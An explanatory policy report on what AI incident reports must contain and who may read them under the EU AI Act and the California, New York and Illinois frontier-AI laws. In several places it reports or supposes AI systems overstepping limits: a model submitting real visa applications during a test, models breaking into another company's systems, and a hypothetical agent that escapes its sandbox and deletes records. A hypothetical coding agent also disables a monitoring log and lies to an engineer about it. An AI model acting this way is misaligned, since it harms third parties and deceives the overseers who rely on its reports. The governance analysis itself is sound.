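# Confidentiality in mandatory AI incident reporting: what regulators receive and what the public sees

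## What incident reports are for, and why some are kept secret

An AI incident report is a notice in which a developer tells a public authority that one of its AI systems has caused, or under some laws nearly caused, a defined kind of harm. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have filed similar reports for decades, but AI companies have only begun to. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also create reporting duties, which the think tank AEI compares in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Most of these laws keep the reports from the public.

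### How an incident comes to light

Under mandatory reporting, a law specifies which events must be reported, by whom, to whom and by when, and a company that fails to report may face a penalty. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues see an advantage in incident reports over periodic filings, in which a company assesses its own risks. An actual event triggers an incident report, so the company has less discretion over what to mention.

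When disclosure is voluntary, the company decides when to disclose and what to say. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case that the AI company Anthropic made public in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself told the government about the episode. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but the incident practices that three federal agencies published later that month are voluntary.

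Public databases are a third source, and they depend mostly on the press. Volunteers and editors at the AI Incident Database collect news stories that members of the public send in. By September 2023 they had linked 2,813 stories to 547 incidents (Dixon and Frase, 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses a machine-learning model to scan the news. Neither can catch an event that no journalist or outsider noticed. News stories also usually lack the technical detail an engineer would need to prevent a repeat. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) attributes this gap partly to a lack of support from companies and governments.

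Dixon and Frase wrote their proposal for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They want mandatory, voluntary and "citizen" reporting (by the public, journalists and watchdog groups) to run side by side, because they argue that each fails alone. Voluntary schemes in American healthcare drew few reports, and states collected data that nobody could compare. A mandate misses whatever falls outside its definitions, and citizens can report only what reaches them. They therefore propose a common minimum of required information, which each agency would adapt to its own field, and an independent board to investigate serious cases.

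Events since then have supported the worry about gaps. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A reporting duty that applies only to the largest developers would not cover whoever released such a worm. Even where reporting is mandatory, the public has learned little from it so far. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, people learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

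### Warning, learning and accountability

According to the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the purpose of incident reports is early warning. Prompt reports let the government assess and respond to a danger while it is still developing. A warning can be short and doesn't have to explain the cause, which the developer may not know yet, but it has to reach someone who can act on it.

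Reports also let others learn from failures, including near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% did major harm, so a scheme limited to disasters would have missed most of the evidence. In AI, Matias and Zhang report that after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. The developers could do this because the story was public. A confidential report to one agency would have helped them only if the agency had passed the lesson on.

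Incident reports can also help hold a company to account. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari (2023) on state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the laws deterred careless practices. Since the reports went to an enforcement office, the result suggests that reporting can discipline a company even if the report isn't made public, though it doesn't show whether publication would have had any further effect.

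These purposes are hard to combine. Wei and Heim find that few schemes are built for both learning and accountability, because a person who expects a fine has good reason not to volunteer a mistake. AI law has not settled which purpose comes first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the purpose of incident reports among the field's unsolved questions. The answer determines whether a report should contain enough to explain the cause or only enough to show that someone should investigate.

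California's law grew out of an attempt to answer this. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill, and convened a group of experts. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), treats incident reporting mainly as a way for government to learn. It argues that regulators would discover harms nobody had thought to list in advance, companies would have a reason to fix problems early, government and industry could coordinate, and costs would stay low because companies incur them only when something goes wrong. It also identifies difficulties, including vague definitions, agencies without enough staff to read the reports, and companies that do not report even when the law requires it. It recommends starting with a narrow list of harms, reviewing the list often, and combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from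 users.

The report does not say how much the public should learn from incident reports. Its chapter on transparency says that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot a technology's harms, and that policy should often favour disclosure to the public. Its chapter on incidents would allow government to keep incident reports confidential to protect proprietary information, and suggests that agencies might share anonymised findings with other developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as an attempt to put the report's recommendations into law, so the report left that question to the bill's drafters.

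### Three reasons for secrecy

In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools. The agent leaves its test environment, enters a freight company's server through an unpatched flaw, and deletes three days of shipping records.

The developer's report will probably describe the flaw and the commands the agent used, since an investigator needs both. Anyone who reads it before the software's maker has issued a fix has an exploit, a working method of using a flaw to make a system do what its owner does not allow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts that specific details of concrete flaws carry this danger, and recommends first telling those who can fix them. It does not accept that general descriptions of a risk carry the same danger, least of all when researchers have already shown the risk in other systems. Wei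 and Heim note that a model's unsafe behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove than a security flaw, which engineers can patch, so a description of how to provoke it may stay dangerous for longer. Keeping reports secret also makes them a target. Experts whom Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted for *Beyond Predictable Paths* warned of leaks from incident reports and of attacks on the reporting system itself.

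A report may also give away a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. To explain why the agent left its test environment, the developer might attach the agent's instructions, the code that connects it to its tools and an account of how the company trained it. Pustozerova and colleagues show that a full description of an agent can include its memory, permissions, software and message logs. A rival could learn a good deal from that. The *California Report* answers that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give sensitive material to a government that stores it securely. Gailmard and colleagues warn that companies also invoke trade secrecy to withhold information that regulators need. In the freight case, a competitor would learn nothing about how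 to build an agent from the number of deleted records.

Confidentiality can also make reports more candid. Suppose an engineer's first draft says that the team knew the test environment had an open internet connection and put off closing it. If the report is going to be public, the company's lawyers may change that sentence to "a configuration issue", removing the most useful fact in the report. Wei and Heim list legal uncertainty and fear of liability among the most common reasons that people and companies give for not reporting, and add that firms that expect a lawsuit may keep less detailed records. Keeping a report from the public does not stop a regulator from using it to fine the company, and may not stop the freight company from obtaining it in court. Preventing those consequences requires a use limitation, which is a rule against using a report for certain purposes, such as punishing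 or suing the company that filed it. Lawmakers can adopt confidentiality without a use limitation, or a use limitation without confidentiality.

### Who needs to know what

A report has several possible readers and can be withheld from some but not others, so the word "secret" is too imprecise for most of these arguments. The agency that receives the report, which in California is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), needs the most information because it must judge how serious the event is, ask questions and perhaps investigate.

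Other parts of government also have a use for incident reports. An emergency office may know little about medical software or freight, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends sharing reports with agencies that know these fields. Legislators need access to the evidence too if it is to inform new laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy.

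Some outsiders can act on a warning, including the victim, the maker of the flawed software and other developers whose models may fail in the same way. That last group matters especially in AI because a trick that gets past one language model's safeguards often works on others, as the *California Report* points out. An agency can warn these outsiders without publishing anything, and such targeted warnings can work at scale. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, began a pilot in 2022 that alerted more than 7,600 organisations to weaknesses in their systems and, according to Gailmard and colleagues, led to fixes for more than 3 million of those weaknesses.

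The last audience is the public, which includes customers choosing a product, researchers looking for patterns, reporters and voters. Gailmard and colleagues compared eleven reporting systems, most of them for drugs, vehicles, aircraft and computer security, and found that every one gave the public some access to its data, though the amount varies widely. The US drug regulator offers a searchable database, while the two aviation systems in the comparison release only anonymised reports or aggregate summaries.

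A report's contents can also be divided into categories. In a 2025 follow-up to its proposal, CSET listed what a mandatory report should include, such as the type of incident, the harm, technical data, those affected and the circumstances. A slightly different division is more useful for questions of secrecy, as the freight case shows.

| Kind of information | In the freight case | Reason for secrecy that might apply |
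|---|---|---|
| That an incident happened | A test agent entered an outside company's server | Candour, but weakly |
| Who was involved | The developer, the model, the freight company | Candour; the victim may also want privacy |
| The harm | Three days of shipping records lost | Candour, since the facts could support a lawsuit |
| The cause | An open connection that the team had left in place | Candour; trade secrets, if the account describes training or monitoring |
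| The method | The flaw and the agent's commands | Danger of attack, at least until a fix is out |

A rule can set different terms for each kind of information and each reader. It could require that Cal OES get everything at once, and that the software's maker and the victim get the method the same day. Other developers could receive the cause without the company's name. The public could learn immediately that an incident had happened and what harm it did, and read about the method once a fix was out. An objection to publishing the agent's commands does not by itself justify hiding the fact that the break-in took place.

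A public-records law, also called a freedom-of-information law, lets anyone ask a government agency for documents it holds and requires the agency to release them unless an exemption applies. An exemption allows the agency to refuse a request but does not by itself forbid it to publish the document, which takes a separate confidentiality rule. Redaction means removing the protected passages and releasing the rest. An agency that redacted the freight report could black out the commands and leave the date and the damage legible, whereas an exemption for the whole report would let it withhold all three.

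SB 53 treats the public and government bodies differently. Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The state attorney general or Cal OES may still share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, a list that does not include victims or other developers.

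## What must be reported, how soon and in what detail

Confidentiality rules affect only the information in a report, which depends on which events companies must report and in how much detail. If a report doesn't have to explain an event's cause, for example, withholding it protects no secret about the cause. California, New York and Illinois require brief reports about a small set of events. The European Union's rules for the most capable models require much more detail about a wider set, so the argument for secrecy may be stronger in the EU than in those states.

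### Which events count in the three states

The state duties fall on frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must report any "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, lists four categories:

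1. Someone without authorisation gains access to a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its outputs), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

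The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, repeat this list almost word for word. They also share California's definition of a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

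The first three categories require actual harm. Only the fourth can cover a near miss, and it is difficult for developers to apply. Suppose a coding agent turns off a monitoring log during ordinary work and tells an engineer that the log is still running. The agent has clearly deceived the engineer, but the company must still decide whether this demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agent in the freight case would not trigger a report in any of the three states because it injured nobody, caused far less than $1 billion in damage and didn't deceive its developer.

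Earlier drafts in both California and New York covered more incidents. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments changed the categories for access to weights and loss of control to require death or bodily injury. A California Legislature bill analysis describes the change as limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm. An earlier New York bill covered certain incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so a company might have had to report one before anyone was harmed.

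Under the narrower list, the states will now receive the least information about the events that precede a disaster. The list is still defensible, because an office with few AI specialists could miss serious reports among many minor ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also recommended starting with few harms.

### How soon a state must hear

The three laws differ more on timing than on definitions.

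| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that one did | The developer learns enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
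| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Reports about models below the frontier threshold | Voluntary, with the law's encouragement | No provision | Voluntary, with the law's encouragement |

New York's shorter deadline was a late compromise. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's terms, which give companies 15 days and require a report only once an incident has definitely taken place. Legislative leaders won the 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" standard, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The reporting duty takes effect on January 1, 2027, under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Illinois's reporting section has no start date of its own, although other duties in the same law begin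 in 2027 and 2028.

The event that starts the reporting period may matter more than the period's length. If a company spent three weeks checking whether its model caused an injury, in California it could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when it finished checking, and then take another 15 days to report. In Illinois the 72 hours start when the company knows enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if nobody there has yet drawn that conclusion. New York's text joins its two starting points with "or" and doesn't specify which applies when they fall on different days. Since a reasonable belief normally comes first, a company that waited for a firm determination would be taking a legal risk.

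The 24-hour rule, seemingly the strictest of these duties, has a gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger to life, but in three of the four categories an event becomes a critical safety incident only after it has caused harm. Read literally, the rule would not cover a developer who learned that a thief was about to use stolen weights in a first attack. The notice can go to the police or another public safety agency instead of the office that handles ordinary reports, and the laws don't specify what it must contain.

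In New York and Illinois, frontier developers of any size must report incidents, but only large ones, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, can be fined for missing a deadline. The civil penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

### What a state report contains

SB 53 directs Cal OES to set up a reporting channel that collects four pieces of information:

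- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- "a short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning the developer's own use of the model.

New York's list is the same. Illinois includes all four items in its instructions for the reporting channel, but the sentence that sets out the developer's duty omits the fourth, internal use. The difference won't matter in practice if the agency's form has a box for internal use and companies fill it in. This information is useful because outsiders can rarely see how a developer uses a model inside the company, and some models are used heavily there before release.

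No state list expressly requires the model's name, the victim's identity, the cause, the supporting evidence or the steps the company has taken. The plain statement will include some of this, and a company may add more. A developer that learns something new after filing "may" send an amended report but doesn't have to, so it could discover the cause a month later and not report it. SB 53's reporting section, reproduced in full by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives Cal OES no express power to demand a fuller account. The matching sections in New York and Illinois don't give their agencies that power either, though New York's act has a separate rulemaking section that may let its office require more.

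This may be enough for an early warning, and a long form would only slow a company down in the first 72 hours. It is less clear why California requires no more detail than New York, when California gives companies 15 days to report and New York gives them 72 hours.

### The EU's two reporting duties

The AI Act contains two duties to report a "serious incident", one for high-risk AI systems and one for the most capable general-purpose models. The definition covers an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes, in wording that the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), its draft guidance on high-risk systems, repeats:

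- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition also depends on harm, but the harm can be much smaller than in the states' catastrophic-risk category and need not be physical. If a hiring tool unlawfully rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, its provider may have to report a serious incident, though none of the state laws would cover it.

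Article 73 sets out the reporting duty for high-risk systems. These include AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. Under the European Commission's *Article 73* (2026), an online text that incorporates the latest amendments, providers normally report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. For some systems, they report instead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

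The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It must do so no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a critical infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement, which broadly means a breach that harms people across several member states.

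Article 73 requires much more after an incident than the state laws do. A provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete report, but a complete one must follow. The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Providers already under equivalent EU reporting rules for certain Annex III systems, and makers of AI medical devices, have to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

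### When Article 73 begins to bind

On paper, Article 73 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, though Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, leaves the start date less clear than most summaries suggest. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, keeps that date as the general date on which the Act applies and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and main obligations for high-risk systems. Those sections now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I lists. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment does not postpone. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that duties the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates.

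In practice, Article 73 probably binds nobody yet. The duty to report belongs to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which provider an authority could fault for not reporting. This reading would fit the usual account in law-firm summaries. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), for example, puts the start of obligations for Annex III systems at December 2, 2027. A regulator could reply that legislators chose which sections to delay and did not include Article 73. The first reading still seems better, because the regulator's would require companies to report on systems before the law has classified them.

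Many older systems will stay outside the duty even after 2027. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act will generally apply to it only after its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without its provider having to file an Article 73 report. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by August 2, 2030.

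The guidance is also behind schedule. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until November 7. Its consultation page, *AI Act* (2025), lists the aims of the reporting duty as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. The draft template has five sections, including administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. The final guidance was due to apply from August 2, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, but no final version appears to have come out by early December.

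### What developers of the most capable models must report

For frontier AI, the more important duty is in Article 55(1)(c), which already applies. It covers providers of systemic-risk models, the Act's most capable class of general-purpose models. They must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Reports are due "without undue delay", but the article doesn't set a deadline in days or list what a report must contain.

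The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in both. The Code is voluntary, though the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. By the account in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide from a law-firm network, Commitment 9 of the Code requires a provider to report nine items to the best of its knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended, or the best estimate;
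2. the harm, and the victim or affected group;
3. the chain of events that led to it, directly or indirectly;
4. the model involved;
5. a description of the available evidence of the model's involvement;
6. what the provider has done or intends to do in response;
7. what the provider recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, which describes the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed or that someone circumvented;
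9. any patterns from the provider's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The first seven belong in the initial report. If the provider doesn't yet know something, it records that fact and files anyway. The deadline runs from the time the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and its length depends on the kind of incident:

| Kind of incident | Initial report due within |
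|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying-out of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A breach must be reported sooner than a death. One likely reason is that an intruder may still be inside the system, so a delay of a few days can increase the damage.

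After the initial report, the provider sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report with all the required information within 60 days of resolving it. It may report similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest one. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident. The provider must also keep its records for at least five years.

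The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. It says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm act legal doubts that this will hold in practice. The firm also criticizes the template for lacking a clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, an official could find it hard to tell whether a provider that leaves "root cause" blank doesn't know the cause or hasn't finished looking for it.

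The EU reports differ most from the American ones in items 8 and 9. "The inputs used" could include the exact text that got past a model's safeguards, which is close to an exploit. Near misses do not trigger a report by themselves, but after a serious incident the provider must disclose related near misses. The AI Office could therefore learn that a company had seen the same failure several times before it caused any harm, a history that no state law requires a company to disclose.

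### A stolen model, reported twice

In a hypothetical case, an outsider steals a contractor's login from an infected laptop. On a Saturday night, the outsider uses it to enter a developer's network and copies the weights of an unreleased frontier model through a backup server, which the company's limits on outgoing data do not cover. The system sends an alert, but nobody on the weekend shift reads it. The company discovers the theft on Monday and cancels the login. It then learns that someone had tried and failed to use the same login two weeks earlier. Nobody has been injured, and there is no sign that anyone has run the stolen model.

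None of the three states requires the company to report the theft. An outsider gained access to the weights and copied them, which meets the first half of the first category, but no death or injury followed. The second category doesn't apply, even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, because a catastrophic risk has to involve something the model does, such as an unsupervised cyberattack, and a person stole the weights. The company did not lose control of the model in a way that hurt anyone, and the model did not deceive it. California's earlier wording had no injury condition for weight theft, so it would have required the company to report.

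Three months later, someone uses the copy in an attack that injures two people. If the company learns of the connection, the theft becomes a critical safety incident. California requires a report within 15 days of that discovery, while New York and Illinois require one within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The company could probably meet its duty by reporting in a few sentences that an outsider copied one of its models' weights on a certain date, that a later attack using the copy injured two people, and that the incident did not arise from internal use. The report would come too late to protect those two people but might still help prevent another attack.

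In the EU, a company that follows the Code would have to file an initial report within five days of discovering the theft on Monday, even though nobody had been harmed. The Act's own list of harms does not include weight theft, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that Article 55 requires no report unless copying the weights counts as serious harm to property. Article 73 would not apply, since the theft did not involve a high-risk system causing one of the listed harms.

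The two kinds of report would hold very different facts.

| Fact | State report, if injury follows | EU reports under the Code | Possible reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date of the theft | Required | Initial report | Little |
| That an outsider copied the weights | Required in substance | Initial report | Damage to the company's reputation |
| Which model it was | Not on the list | Initial report | Commercial, since the model is unreleased |
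| The stolen credential and the route through the backup server | Not on the list | Initial report, in the chain of events | Another attacker could use the same route |
| What the network logs show | Not on the list | Described in the initial report | They may reveal how the company stores its models |
| The alarm that nobody read | Not on the list | Final report at the latest, as a failed safeguard | It could support a lawsuit |
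| The failed attempt two weeks earlier | Not on the list | Final report at the latest, as a related near miss | It could support a lawsuit |

The Code does not fit this case perfectly. Its root cause analysis starts from the model's outputs, but no output led to the theft, so the company would have to report the unread alarm and the gap at the backup server under failed safeguards. It is also unclear when the four-weekly updates should stop. The company can close the route the thieves used within days, but it can't recall the copied weights, so it might call the incident resolved while the stolen model is still in circulation.

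If Cal OES published the state version on the day it arrived, a thief would gain almost nothing from it, and a security engineer at another developer would gain little. She would learn that someone had stolen a model, but not that her own backup servers might have the same gap. The EU version would let her check for the gap that afternoon, but it would be just as useful to the next thief until every developer with the gap had closed it.

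## How California, New York and Illinois keep reports from the public

Developers and members of the public report incidents in California through a secure online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page titled with SB 53's official name. Large frontier developers also use the portal to file summaries of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models inside the company. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

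Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53's rules on incident reports, mainly determines what officials may do with these documents. It allows the public almost no access but gives officials wide discretion to share incident reports within government. New York and Illinois copied most of the section, with changes that affect who can read a report.

### Inside Cal OES

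The section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires Cal OES to limit access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. This rule comes right after the one on internal-use summaries, so legislators probably had those summaries in mind. But the wording is broad enough to cover a report of an incident that the developer says arose from internal use. The rule would probably apply, for example, to a report that a model injured someone while its developer was using it for research, whereas SB 53 sets no comparable limit on which officials can read a report that the model injured a customer.

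That difference could matter because the portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which Cal OES leads but which has many other members. FindLaw's copy of the statute that set up the centre lists the state attorney general's office, the Highway Patrol, the public universities, an association of utilities, the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security among them. Under SB 53, it is unclear whether an FBI officer at the centre may simply read an incident report or whether Cal OES must first "transmit" it to the federal government, a step that would require officials to weigh the risks of sharing it.

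The centre must also warn government agencies and private partners about cyberattacks while preserving business confidentiality. An analyst who learned from an incident report that attackers were exploiting a flaw could therefore alert the companies that run the affected software without sending them the report. SB 53 restricts the transmission of reports but doesn't mention warnings drawn from them, so such warnings may be California's best way to reach victims and other developers.

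The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish the internal-use assessments on their own websites, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, developers had to send only summaries, in confidence, to Cal OES. The committee listed this among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

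### An exemption for the whole report

SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: incident reports submitted to Cal OES, internal-use risk assessments, and reports from employees who use the law's whistleblower protections. The exemption covers the whole document, so Cal OES can withhold even information that would not help an attacker, has no commercial value and has already been published.

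The Public Records Act is usually more selective. An agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt passages. The Act also has a general exemption for records that no specific exemption covers. To use it, an agency must show that, on the facts of the case, the public interest in withholding the record clearly outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

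If a journalist asked Cal OES for the short report in the stolen-model case, the agency could refuse under SB 53 because the law exempts incident reports as a category. Under the general exemption, it would have to explain what harm would follow from disclosing the date or the number of people injured, and it would struggle to do so.

California's constitution requires legislators to justify a law that limits public access to government records. In SB 53's final section, the California Legislature wrote one sentence of justification, saying that publishing details from the reports might endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. It didn't mention trade secrets there, or the hope that companies will be more candid in private. Its reasons also support less secrecy than the law provides. If a report may contain dangerous information, that is a reason to check it for dangerous passages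 rather than to withhold all of it. The need to protect the response to an incident ends when the response does, but the exemption has no end date.

The practical case for the blanket rule is that an emergency office with few AI specialists may not recognise which technical details are dangerous, and it can't take back a passage it has released by mistake. But a report need contain only a date, a reason and a short statement. Short reports are easier to check, and the shortest are the least likely to contain anything harmful, although checking each one line by line might still seem like a lot of work for little public benefit.

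The exemption may not protect companies that report more than they have to. It covers "a report of a critical safety incident", and GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. A developer that reported a similar event anyway could not be sure that its report qualified. Cal OES might still be able to withhold the report under the Act's general exemption or another one, but the developer would have less certainty than one that reported only what the law required, which could discourage companies from reporting near misses.

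The company can still publish its own report, since the exemption applies only to public bodies. A member of the public who files a report can also post a copy online. Employees have less freedom. SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect certain staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but they don't mention the press.

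### Voluntary release and lawsuits

In *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012), a state appeals court described the Public Records Act's exemptions as permissive, meaning an agency may choose to release an exempt record. SB 53 contains no separate ban on release, so on this reading Cal OES could publish an incident report if it thought the public needed to see it.

The statute on the cybersecurity centre makes this less certain. It requires the centre to write a guide by January 1, 2027 on how government and industry should share information about AI-related cyber threats. A clause in the same subdivision provides that any Cal OES record "exempt from disclosure to the public under express provisions" of the Public Records Act "shall not be disclosed to the public". A developer could argue that this turns SB 53's exemption into a ban on disclosure. A newspaper could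 reply that the clause concerns only the guide, and that SB 53's exemption isn't an express provision of the Public Records Act because it is in a different code. The developer could answer that the Act expressly recognises exemptions in other state laws.

The next clause gives the newspaper some support, because it makes cyber-threat information shared under the guide confidential and allows only approved state employees and contractors to receive it. Legislators evidently knew how to write a strict confidentiality rule when they wanted one, and SB 53 has nothing like it. No court appears to have decided the question, and a cautious agency will probably avoid becoming the test case.

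Cal OES also has a reason not to show a report to even one outsider, because under the Public Records Act, an agency that discloses an exempt record to one member of the public generally loses the right to withhold it from others. If Cal OES sent the stolen-model report to a rival developer to help the rival check its own backup servers, a journalist could argue that the exemption no longer applied. Cal OES would run less of this risk if it sent a warning without the report.

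The two people injured in the attack could sue the company and demand its copy of the report, along with related emails and logs. The company could not use SB 53's exemption to refuse, but it could claim that some passages were trade secrets or privileged, and the judge might order the plaintiffs' lawyers to keep those passages confidential.

If the plaintiffs asked Cal OES instead, the agency could claim California's privilege for official information that it received in confidence. That privilege is absolute when a statute forbids disclosure. Otherwise, a judge weighs the need for confidentiality against the need for the evidence. The dispute over the centre's statute could therefore matter in court too. SB 53 doesn't limit the use of incident reports in lawsuits, and it expressly preserves existing rights and remedies. New York and Illinois don't let private parties sue over a violation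 of their AI acts, but both also preserve other legal claims.

### Who else in government may see a report

Before Cal OES or California's attorney general sends an incident report to lawmakers or other government bodies, officials must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. They may share the report even if they find such risks. They may also decide not to share it with anyone, and SB 53 doesn't require them to record a reason or tell the Legislature that the report exists. Lawmakers might first learn of it from the state's yearly anonymised summary.

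SB 53's redaction rule covers documents that developers publish, and the law doesn't give companies a right to redact an incident report. CalMatters (2025) nevertheless reported that even the copies sent to legislators and the Governor may have redactions to hide what companies call trade secrets. Officials who "strongly consider" a trade secret might remove a passage before forwarding a report, but that would be their decision.

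The three states differ on several points:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive an incident report from the state | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| Risks of sharing | Officials must "strongly consider" them | The office "may consider" them | Officials must "strongly consider" them |
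| Forwarded copies | No separate rule | Remain exempt from the state's public-records law | No separate rule |
| Forwarding of internal-use summaries | No express power | Allowed | No express power |
| Other exempt documents | Internal-use assessments, whistleblower reports | Internal-use assessments | Internal-use assessments, whistleblower reports, unredacted audit reports, auditors' work papers |

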